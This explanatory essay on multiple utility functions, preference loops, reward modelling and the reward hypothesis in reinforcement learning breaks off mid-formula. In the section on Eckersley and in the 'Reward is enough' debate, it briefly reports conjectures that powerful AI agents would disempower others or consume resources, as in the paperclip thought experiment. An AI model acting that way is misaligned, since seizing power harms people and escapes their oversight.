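Majority vote meets the three conditions but doesn't always produce a transitive ranking, and unanimity doesn't always produce a complete one. Adding up the points in the table always gives a complete and transitive ranking, but it breaks the second condition. All three options start with 3 points. If the second sub-utility's ranking changes from BCA to BAC, A rises to 4 points and B stays at 3. Moving C below A in one ranking has put A ahead of B, even though every sub-utility still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

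Arrow's rules can use only rankings. The weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem also uses strengths of preference, which requires a common scale.

### Multiplying utilities

Multiplying gains in utility removes the need for a common scale. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains, where each gain is the bargainer's utility from the agreement minus their utility from no deal. If one bargainer's scale doubles, every product doubles, so the choice stays the same. The method still needs the no-deal outcome as a zero point. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* describes the result as a compromise between maximising total utility and equalising it, with more emphasis on the total.

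The product of the two utilities is 16 for the compromise (4, 4) and 0 for both (10, 0) and (0, 10), so maximizing the product selects the compromise. No weighted sum can rank the compromise above both extremes. A fair coin toss between the extremes scores higher than the compromise, because each expected utility is 5 and their product is 25.

Scott Garrabrant's theory of choice, geometric rationality, builds on this idea. The agent calculates the expected value of each sub-utility under a gamble, then multiplies the results, or takes a weighted geometric mean if some sub-utilities have more power. Suppose one option gives two sub-utilities payoffs of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each option has a product of 0. A fair coin toss between the options gives each sub-utility an expected payoff of ½, for a product of ¼, so the agent strictly prefers the toss to either option.

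Preferring the coin toss violates independence. The agent is indifferent between the two options, so it should stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with the second. Those mixtures are the coin toss and the second option itself. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that a random choice can beat both options because the rule multiplies the sub-utilities' expected payoffs. If it multiplied the payoffs first and then averaged, the toss would have a value of 0.

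Every gamble still gets one number, so the agent has no loop at any one moment. Its preferences can change as events unfold, however. In an example of Garrabrant's, a couple must choose between Atlanta, which Alice prefers, and Boston, which Bob prefers more strongly. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California. The following numbers fit the story:

| City | Bob's utility | Alice's utility | Product |
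|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| California | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Without the job, they would choose Boston, but they have to plan before they know whether the job is available. California with Boston as the fallback gives Bob 8.8 on average and Alice 1, for a product of 8.8. Making Atlanta the fallback gives Bob 8.2 and Alice 1.4, for a product of about 11.5. They therefore plan on Atlanta, since Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants.

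If the job falls through and they recalculate, they will want Boston, and a trader could charge them for the switch. Garrabrant replies that they should keep to their plan, because fairness between them takes into account what might have happened. A critic answers that "Atlanta after losing the job" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", and that one utility function can represent the couple once the outcomes include this fact. Maurice escaped his loop by redescribing his outcomes in the same way.

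Garrabrant applies the same rule to one person in *Respecting your Local Preferences*. A part that wants to save the world has two thirds of the power, and a part that wants to play video games has one third. The person could be in any of five worlds, numbered 1 to 5. Full-time work produces one unit of useful work in world 1, two in world 2, and so on, while full-time play produces one unit of play in any world. If the parts bargained separately in each world, the person would work two thirds of the time everywhere, for a total of 10 units of work and 1⅔ of play across the five worlds. If they bargained once over the whole plan, the person would work full-time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and play full-time in worlds 1 and 2, for 12 units of work and 2 of play. Both parts gain from the single bargain, but if the person is in world 5, the part that wants to play gets nothing and still has to honour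 the deal.

### Coalitions inside one agent

Majority vote and unanimity are special cases of a more general rule. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2019) examines what remains of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without completeness, transitivity or continuity. Hara, Ok and Riella suggest the answer suits a decision-maker made up of distinct individuals.

The agent has a list of coalitions of sub-utilities. It finds X at least as good as Y unless some coalition blocks this judgement, which happens when every member of the coalition prefers Y. In the working-paper version, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) prove that any preferences over gambles fit some such list if they satisfy independence and count every gamble as at least as good as itself. With three sub-utilities, different lists produce different rules:

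| Coalitions that can block | Rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, 2 alone, 3 alone | Unanimity | Gaps |
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | Majority vote | Loops |
| 1, 2 and 3 together | One supporter is enough | Indifference that isn't transitive |
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3 | The first sub-utility and one other must agree | Indifference that isn't transitive |
| 1 alone | The first sub-utility decides | The others have no influence |

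Preferences are complete exactly when they can be represented by a list of coalitions in which every pair of coalitions shares a utility function. If the preferences are also continuous, they have no loops of strict preference exactly when they can be represented by a list in which some utility function belongs to every coalition.

When preferences are complete, the agent strictly prefers X to Y only if every member of some coalition does. A common member belongs to every coalition, so each step to a preferred option raises its utility. This prevents loops, because a loop would have to return that utility to its starting value. Conversely, an agent that ranks every pair of gambles, satisfies independence and continuity, and has no loops must behave as if one member could veto every strict preference. That member may be a blend of the original sub-utilities, such as a weighted sum.

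A similar structure can describe an agent with one utility function and several sets of beliefs. Nakamura and Yanagita add a mild version of transitivity, under which an agent can't find a gamble both at least as good as a sure $200 and no better than a sure $100. If the agent's preferences are also complete, they can be represented by averaging a strict comparison and a lenient one. When the world has only two possible states, this representation reduces to ordinary expected utility.

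### Living with a loop

An agent can also keep its loop and choose at random. Suppose two players each name an option, and the option preferred by a majority of the sub-utilities wins. With A, B and C from the first table, this is rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option a third of the time wins and loses equally often, whatever the opponent names. Against any other mixture, an opponent can win more often than they lose. For example, if a player picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always names C wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time.

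The even lottery is the game's Nash equilibrium, and no option beats it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that an unbeaten lottery exists for any finite set of options. If one option beats all the others, the lottery picks it for certain.

An agent like Mr. S. can use the lottery to choose from the full set of jobs, even though for each job there is another he prefers. But if he draws A, he still prefers C and would pay to swap, so he has to treat the draw as final.

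The lottery may also lose when the sub-utilities vote on it directly. Suppose each gives its second choice 1.5 points instead of 1. The lottery is then worth about 1.17 to each of them, but every option is worth more than that to two of the three, so a majority would vote to replace the lottery with any of the options. This can happen even though the option the lottery draws wins and loses equally often against a rival.

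### Training on preferences that loop

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single number, its reward, and predicts the choice from the difference between the two rewards. So it can't represent a preference loop, although the pooled judgements of many people may contain one.

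Suppose 90% of raters prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If the raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks A first, C second and B last, in line with their average win rates of 65%, 50% and 35%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, credit Munos and colleagues (2024) with introducing the different goal of training the model towards the equilibrium of the preference game. In the example, the model at equilibrium produces C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each. Against A, this mixture wins 60% of comparisons when it draws C, 10% when it draws B and 50% when it draws A, for a weighted average of exactly 50%. It also wins 50% of comparisons against B and against C. This method therefore mostly produces C, while the other favours A.

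Huang and colleagues split preferences into an ordered part and a cyclic part. In the example, A beats B by 40 percentage points more than an even split, and B beats C and C beats A by 10 each. Averaging each response's results gives ordered scores of 10 for A, 0 for C and −10 for B. Subtracting the differences between these scores leaves a pure loop in which each response beats the next by 20. (The real model uses log-odds instead of percentage points.)

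For responses y and y′, the model's score is

r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀWv′,

where r is an ordinary reward, v and v′ are lists of numbers describing the two responses, and W is a matrix chosen so that swapping the responses reverses the sign. In two dimensions, each response is like a clock hand that beats any hand less than half a turn ahead of it. Hands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form a loop. But there is no position for a fourth hand that beats all three, because they don't fit within half a turn. An earlier method had only this cyclic part. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number is enough for every loop. With a separate reward, the fourth response can simply get a high one.

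The emphasis also changes during training. In the main setting, the first round doubles the ordered part and ignores the cyclic part, and later rounds move towards equal emphasis on both.

| Test | Ordered part only | Cyclic part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best response, Gemma-2B (RewardBench 2) | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Picking the best response, Llama-3.1-8B (RewardBench 2) | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |
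| Win rate of a model trained on the Gemma-2B preferences (Arena-Hard) | 40.9% | 42.1% | 46.8% |

The last figure also reflects changing the emphasis during training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of response quality, the full method had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than with fixed emphasis.

The gains on RewardBench 2 are small, and removing some of the model's components changed its scores by similar amounts, sometimes improving them. The cyclic part may also have learned some ordinary ranking information, because its numbers didn't average to zero as the theory requires. None of these benchmarks measures how often human preferences loop. A more direct test used artificial data with a loop of three responses and a fourth that beat them all. The combined model found the best response faster and ended up more accurate, which shows that it can learn loops when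 they exist.

### Loops among moral principles

Moral principles can produce loops too. In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued from such loops that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single objective function. Eckersley thinks AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem, since its limits on comparing preferences may not apply to them. The argument rests instead on theorems about populations, such as this one from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, with illustrative numbers:

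1. Start with a million people at a welfare level of 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Everyone already there gains, so this isn't worse.
2. Put everyone at level 2 instead. If enough people were added, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to level 3, which is clearly better.
4. Yet the original million at level 100 seem at least as good as any number of people at level 3.

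The last step closes the loop, so any single ranking must violate at least one of the four principles. Eckersley traces such conflicts to competing aims, including total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering. A weighted sum of these aims doesn't help much, because weights that suit today's population could let one aim outweigh all the others in a much larger population.

Some philosophers respond by rejecting a principle. Michael Huemer, for example, accepts that a large enough population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a contested answer into a machine, and proposes leaving some comparisons open. At least two must stay open, because if only one did, the other three would settle it by transitivity.

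The system could also assign probabilities to different rankings. No ranking satisfies all four principles, so the chances of violating each one must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. Similarly, in a loop of three preferences, at least one must have a one-third or greater chance of being violated. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reach that minimum if each has a one-third chance of being right, because each violates a different preference in the loop.

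A system that leaves some comparisons undecided still has to act. It could wait, ask a person or choose at random, but Eckersley says none of these options is ideal. Like a system with a single utility function, it will sometimes violate a principle, although choosing at random keeps it from always violating the same one.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents whose objectives are uncertain will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley proves neither conjecture. The second is doubtful if more power would help with most of the objectives an agent is considering, because the agent would then have a reason to disempower others despite its uncertainty.

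### Can enough sub-utilities explain anything?

If an observer can add sub-utilities freely, the idea of competing sub-utilities can fit any behaviour. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider an agent that picks one option from every possible menu. They look for a set of rankings where each choice is the best on its menu according to at least one ranking. With N options in total, N − 1 rankings can explain any set of choices.

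To see why, suppose the agent doesn't choose option b from the full menu. Each other option has a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the agent chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the agent chooses b, some option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option first explains the choice because b comes next.

Two rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among three options, if each choice can follow either ranking. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, C over A, and A when all three are available. The ranking CBA (best to worst) accounts for the choice of C over A, and ABC accounts for the rest.

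Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest number of rankings that can explain the choices, because an explanation with fewer rankings is more meaningful. They prove that as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. So explaining choices over a large set of options with only two or three rankings would be a real finding.

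The number of rankings is a crude measure, though. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one simple rule, but explaining the choices takes ten rankings if the list has 1,024 wines. If someone always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale, explaining the choices takes almost as many rankings as there are candidates, although a balance between two opposed considerations explains them better. Kalai and colleagues therefore call for more structured explanations, which would also specify when each ranking applies. In one of their examples, a customer picks chicken over steak, but picks steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, and which one applies depends on whether frog's legs are on the menu, perhaps because they are a sign of a good kitchen.

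Fixing how the sub-utilities combine helps a theory rule out behaviour only if their number is also limited. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies models in which several utility functions jointly determine each choice. If the scale of the functions doesn't matter, five functions for each departure from ordinary rational choice are generally enough to explain an agent's behaviour. A theory that allows that many therefore rules out very little.

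To test the idea, an observer has to specify the sub-utilities or the rule before seeing the choices. May described the partners by three criteria, and majority vote among the criteria predicted only one of the eight possible patterns of choice. Even with unlimited sub-utilities, the coalition rule always satisfies independence, so no list of coalitions can explain someone who makes both popular choices in Allais's problem.

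## The single reward signal in learning agents

An observer who studies an agent's choices has to infer which function, if any, explains them. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, the designer usually supplies the function, and the agent then learns to maximise it.

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training pushes the policy towards the highest expected return, which is the sum

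r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards, works as a utility function over whole histories.

Because the return ranks histories, an agent with a single reward can still cycle through the same states. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a marathon runner who wants to beat the previous day's time. If the runner is rewarded for improving and not penalized for slowing down, the best policy is to alternate between the two. The runner simply likes improving, even though the behavior looks like a preference loop. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to add such intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. Roughly, the penalty for slipping back must be as large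 as the reward for improving.

### What a single reward requires

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which goals the hypothesis holds for in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories of what the agent has observed and done, and over gambles between those histories.

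If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function u represents them. A designer can then reward each step by the amount it raises u. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose a gambler's utility is the square root of their total winnings. Winning $4 raises it from 0 to 2 if they had won nothing before, but only from 10 to about 10.2 if they had already won $100. The reward for the same $4 is about ten times as large in the first case.

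Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. For that, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and let A and B be two possible continuations. Putting t in front of both must multiply the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t:

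u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The axiom itself uses gambles because preferences don't have numerical values. For example, when γ(t) is 1, an agent with an equal chance of A and B must be indifferent to whether the step t delays A or B.

The discounted sum follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A),

and u(t) can serve as the reward, since it depends only on t. Applying the same equation to the first step of A, then to the next, produces the whole sum. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any goal a Markov reward represents in this way satisfies all five axioms.

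The gambler satisfies the first four axioms and violates the fifth. With nothing in hand, the gambler prefers a sure $4, with a utility of 2, to a coin flip for $9, with an average utility of 1.5. With $100 in hand, the gambler slightly prefers the flip, which has an average utility of 10.22, against 10.20 for the sure $4. Under the fifth axiom, an earlier step can weaken or erase a preference but can't reverse it, so no Markov reward fits the gambler's preferences. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this result to all the standard risk-averse utility functions, for agents with a fixed discount factor.

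### A task with two buttons

Even very small tasks can be out of reach. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe one with two states and two actions, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. Imagine a robot that alternates between a kitchen and an office, starting in the kitchen, and presses a red or a blue button at each stop. Write k for the rewards in the kitchen and o for those in the office. Each policy repeats the same two rewards forever, so we only need to compare one round:

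| Kitchen | Office | Return from one round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | k(red) + γo(blue) | Yes |
| Blue | Red | k(blue) + γo(red) | Yes |
| Red | Red | k(red) + γo(red) | No |
| Blue | Blue | k(blue) + γo(blue) | No |

Whatever rewards the designer picks, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones are too.

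The task breaks the fifth axiom in the same way the gambler does. If the agent pressed red in the kitchen, blue is better in the office, and if it pressed blue, red is better. The designer can fix this by adding the last button pressed to the state and rewarding any press that differs from it.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues that risk-averse goals and some goals with several objectives disprove Sutton's claim, while Bowling and colleagues treat such cases as marking its limits. The dispute is mostly about how much a designer may put into the state. If the state can include the full history, every goal that satisfies the first four axioms can be expressed as a reward, much as every preference loop disappears if the options can be redescribed freely. But using full histories is impractical, because thirty presses of two buttons can produce more than a billion of them, far too many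 for an agent to learn about one by one.

Abel and colleagues also measured how often a task has no matching Markov reward. They generated random tasks, each a list of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no matching reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often designers meet the problem. Designers can check a task with Abel and colleagues' efficient algorithm, which finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm requires a known environment, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

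Using several rewards removes the obstacle. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies that don't randomise, there is a list of Markov rewards that picks out that set. For the robot, one reward could count red presses and another blue presses, and the designer could set a minimum for each.

### A ranked list of rewards

Dropping the continuity axiom also leads to several reward signals. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if preferences satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, an ordered list of utilities can represent them. An agent with these lexicographic preferences uses each later utility only to break ties in the ones before it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman extended the theorem to agents that act over many steps in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025).

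Their main case is an outcome so bad that no gain makes up for any added chance of it. Suppose a delivery robot must above all avoid injuring anyone. An injury gets the pair (−1, 0), and a safe day with n parcels delivered gets (0, n):

| Route | Chance of injury | Parcels if nobody is hurt | Average pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | (−0.001, 999) |
| Quiet streets | 0 | 10 | (0, 10) |
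| Cycle path | 0 | 12 | (0, 12) |

The robot prefers the quiet streets to the main road, however many parcels the main road would allow. It prefers the cycle path to the quiet streets because they are equally safe and the cycle path allows two more parcels. Continuity would require some gamble between the cycle path and a guaranteed injury to be exactly as good as the quiet streets. No such gamble exists, because the gamble is worse than the quiet streets if it carries any chance of injury and better if it carries none.

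A single reward could deduct a million parcels for each injury. The main road would then score 999 − 1,000 = −1, and the robot would avoid it. But if the risk there fell to one in a million, the road would score about 999 and the robot would take it. A larger penalty would only lower the level of risk at which the robot starts taking the road.

If the fifth axiom holds with a fixed discount factor, the formula for the return stays the same, except that each reward is a list. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, with suitable discounting in a finite environment, some policy that never randomises is best from every starting state, just as with a single reward. The robot's preferences are also complete and transitive, so they contain no loop for a trader to exploit, although no single utility function represents them.

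But an absolute priority can be too strict. If two routes differ in risk by even one in a trillion, the number of parcels doesn't affect the choice between them. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that ranked lists suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. With finitely many routes, for instance, there is a smallest difference in risk, so a large enough penalty will outweigh any number of parcels.

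### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects might need to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They saw learning with several objectives as a special case, since one reward can represent a weighted combination of goals.

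In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues answer that the single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with one entry. They point out that weighted sums can't select some efficient compromises, and that no single number can represent lexicographic preferences. They also argue that an agent with separate rewards adapts faster. If a delivery robot learns how each route affects parcels and energy use separately, it can choose a new route as soon as its owner decides that energy matters more. A robot that has learned only from a combined score would have to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues find the pebble collector alarming because it resembles a well-known thought experiment in which an AI uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

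The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues' argument requires only that a single reward be enough to produce intelligence, which could be true even if a single reward can't express every goal. Vamplew and colleagues grant that an agent trained this way might develop several goals of its own, just as selection for reproduction gave animals separate drives for food and water. But they think designers should specify the goals directly instead of waiting for them to develop. A second reward makes the pebble collector safer only if the designer has thought of what the first one leaves out.

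Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that the relative value of food and water keeps changing, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) reply in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that this alone doesn't rule out a single reward, because the state can include how hungry and thirsty the animal is. They see a bigger difficulty in drives that act as limits, as when an animal gathers food while keeping risk within a budget.

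Suppose an animal wants as many berries as possible with at most a 5% risk of injury. The woods offer 10 berries at a 10% risk, the field offers 4 at no risk, and staying home offers none at no risk. The animal prefers the field to the woods because the woods exceed its risk limit. But if each option is mixed half and half with staying home, the animal prefers the woods mixture, which averages 5 berries at a 5% risk, to the field mixture, which averages 2 at no risk. This reversal violates independence. The animal's best plan is to visit the woods half the time and the field half the time, for an average of 7 berries at a 5% risk. Under a single reward, a mixture of two options never scores higher than both of them, so no single reward could make this plan the only best one.

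To address the need to adapt, Silver and Sutton later suggested that a neural network could select and combine signals from the environment according to the user's goal, in a passage quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. This would make the weighting more flexible, but the agent would still learn from the single reward that the network outputs.

### Goals that cannot be compared

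A single reward also forces every pair of outcomes into a ranking or a tie. The reward hypothesis requires this property, called completeness, so a designer can't write a reward function for a goal that leaves some outcomes incomparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They don't propose abandoning rewards, but they want designers to know what they lose by using rewards and to consider other ways of describing goals.

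Hamidi and Deacon go further and argue that completeness fails for living things, because evolution produces species, such as grass and grasshoppers, that no single scale can rank. This argument is weaker than their one about limits, because an individual grasshopper could still have complete preferences over everything it might do, even if nothing ranks grasshoppers against grass.

Abel and Ho list ten alternatives to the Markov reward, including constraints, ranked lists and logical formulas about the order of events. By their account, eight can express goals that a Markov reward can't. The Markov reward's main advantage is easy computation, because an algorithm can work out the value of each state from the values of the states that may come next. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers may have chosen the usual assumptions about how rewards add up largely because those assumptions keep this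 calculation simple.

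## Whether one utility function makes an agent easier to understand

A single utility function may also make an agent easier for people to understand, which was Omohundro's second reason for favoring one.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe an online shop that must decide whether to refund a customer who reports a faulty product, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). The shop can refund the customer immediately, or pay €2 to have the product shipped back and inspect it. Suppose, in a variant of this example, that a program makes the decision. It cares about m, the euros the shop loses, and d, the days an honest customer waits for a refund:

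u = −m − 3d

The exchange rate between two attributes is how much of one the agent would give up to gain a unit of the other. This program would pay up to €3 to spare an honest customer a day's wait, and an auditor who thinks that is too little can object to that specific figure. In general, the exchange rate is the ratio of the utility function's slopes with respect to the two attributes, and it can vary. With u = −m − d²/2, the program would pay roughly €10 to take a day off a ten-day wait and €20 to take a day off a twenty-day wait. The utility scale is arbitrary, but doubling every utility doubles both slopes, so exchange rates stay the same.

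The function can also be used to predict choices. Suppose the product costs €20, an inspection takes four days, and the program assigns probability p to the customer being honest. An immediate refund has a utility of −20. If the program orders an inspection and the customer is honest, the shop pays €22 and the customer waits four days, for a utility of −34. If the customer is lying, the shop loses the €2 inspection fee, for a utility of −2. The expected utility of an inspection is −2 − 32p, so the program refunds immediately if p is above about 0.56.

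At p = 0.7, the program refunds the €20 product without an inspection. For a €50 product, an immediate refund is worth −50 and an inspection −45.4, so the program will inspect. An observer can predict this even if the program has never handled a €50 product. If the shop then learns that the customer has lied before, p falls but the €3 exchange rate stays the same, so the observer can tell a change in the program's beliefs from a change in its preferences.

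Beliefs and tastes are harder to separate by watching choices. An immediate refund on the €20 product fits p = 0.7 and €3 a day, but it also fits p = 0.5 and €5 a day. The observer would have to find out what the program pays to save a day when the customer is certainly honest. Savage's way of separating beliefs from tastes also requires that an outcome's value not depend on the state of the world. Benavoli and colleagues don't assume this, so their method learns the overall value of each action without splitting it into belief and taste.

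Finally, a utility function is compact. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, but a hundred numbers are enough to rank all the options and every gamble among them.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The predictions about refunds came from a particular utility function. We can't predict anything from knowing only that an agent maximises some function, because any behaviour fits some function, as Shah objected to Yudkowsky. Grace illustrates the objection with a creature that only twitches.

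Suppose the creature twitches left or right at each moment, and its policy determines which way it twitches after every possible history h. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise. The creature's total utility is the sum of these values up to its first departure from the policy, so it can't gain by departing once to live longer. Following the policy scores 1 at every moment, and any other behaviour gives a lower total, so the creature maximises its total utility.

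An observer who has seen an agent twitch left and then right still can't predict its third twitch. One function of this kind rewards left, right, left, another rewards left, right, right, and both fit the first two twitches.

Shah concluded that proving an AI system maximises expected utility is not enough to prove that it is dangerous. An argument that it is dangerous needs another premise, such as that people will build AI systems to pursue goals, which Shah thinks is likely. Shah also expects that an agent with an explicitly written utility function would usually pursue a goal, because people can only write down fairly simple functions.

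We can give the claim content by restricting what the function can depend on. The forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* lets it depend only on the final state. Suppose a robot can move to any of three rooms every hour, but only its location at five o'clock matters. The robot always stays in whichever room it starts in. It stays in the kitchen when it could go to the office, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the office. It also stays in the office when it could go to the kitchen, so the two must be equally good. The same reasoning applies to the third room. The robot's behaviour therefore fits only a function that gives all three rooms the same value, and we can reject the claim that it is trying to reach a particular room.

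The post proves a general version of this result for settings without chance where the agent has no memory outside the state. The result no longer holds if the function can also reward what happens along the way, because a large enough reward for each hour of staying put makes staying optimal. Ruling out such rewards also excludes some reasonable goals, such as that of the author in Ngo's example, who wants readers every year for a thousand years.

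A commenter on Ngo's post suggested a looser restriction, which treats two histories as the same outcome if the difference wouldn't matter to any designer or selection process. One random series of twitches would then count the same as another, so no utility function could rank the creature's series above the others. Yudkowsky has replied to Shah that training AI systems on results would remove strange preferences over histories, such as a preference for going round in circles. This claim about training is plausible, but the utility theorems don't establish it.

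### A single function can still be unreadable

Suppose outcomes differ in twenty yes-or-no features. There are then 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and a utility function can give each one an unrelated number. If each feature instead adds a fixed amount to the total utility, twenty numbers are enough to describe the function.

The refund program was easy to read because its function was a short sum. Such a sum works only if the agent's preferences about one attribute don't depend on the others. A diner who prefers red wine with steak but white wine with fish doesn't meet this condition. The diner may have consistent preferences and a single utility function, but no fixed number represents how much they like red wine.

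Developers often use a neural network as the utility function. A network with millions of parameters that outputs one number for each outcome is a single utility function, and anyone can run it to compare two outcomes. But its parameters don't readily show which outcomes it scores highly. An observer can estimate exchange rates by changing the inputs slightly, though a rate measured in one situation may not hold in another.

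### What a total hides

Even when an observer knows the total value of each action, the total doesn't show why the agent prefers one action to another. Reward decomposition addresses this by splitting the reward into named parts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and each term on the right is the expected return from one part of the reward. Suppose a self-driving car is deciding whether to overtake:

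| Part of the reward | Overtake | Stay behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Avoiding collisions | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Keeping to the right lane | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Smooth driving | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | +2 |

The totals show only that overtaking is better by 2, while the parts show that the car accepts four times the expected collision penalty to make progress. A passenger might object to that trade-off but not to a car that reached the same totals with no added risk.

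*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to present such comparisons. A reward difference explanation shows the whole last column. A minimal sufficient explanation lists only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In this example, progress is enough, because its advantage of 6 exceeds the combined disadvantages of 5. The shorter explanation is easier to understand, but it leaves out the collision risk.

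Reward decomposition began as a way to make learning more efficient. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces the method to van Seijen and colleagues in 2017, and Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it for explanations in 2019. The 2022 paper also found that, in two simulated environments, seeing the reward components helped people judge what agents preferred.

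An earlier experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), tested how well 124 people understood an agent. Some saw only bars showing the parts of its expected reward, some only maps of the features that affected its decisions, some both and some neither. People who saw both understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. Those who saw the bars, with or without the maps, did significantly better than those who didn't. The maps had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Because the comparison for the bars included people who also saw the maps, it doesn't show how much the bars help on their own.

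The designer usually has to choose the parts before training, so the explanation can only use the designer's categories. According to the 2022 survey, people also need further explanation before they can act on this information. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combines the parts with a display of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

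Vamplew and colleagues list easier explanation as one advantage of separate rewards. But the car still maximises the sum of its rewards, so it has a single utility function. These experiments support showing people the parts of that function, but they aren't evidence that agents need several competing ones.

### When two utilities look like one

An observer may not notice that an agent has more than one utility function if no designer has labeled them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a rational person with two utility functions has to choose between options she can't compare, she will look like someone with one utility function who makes random mistakes. They assume that she weights the first function by w and the second by 1 − w, and that w varies slightly from one choice to the next.

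The collector from earlier can't rank the painting against the piano. The painting is better by 2 on her first function and worse by 1 on her second, so she picks it when 2w is greater than 1 − w, or when w is above one third. If w averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the painting about 75% of the time. An observer could explain this with one function, 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, which gives the painting 1.4 and the piano 1.2. The 25% of choices that go to the piano would look like errors.

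In general, let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y on the two functions, t the average weight and τ its standard deviation. The probability that she picks x is approximately

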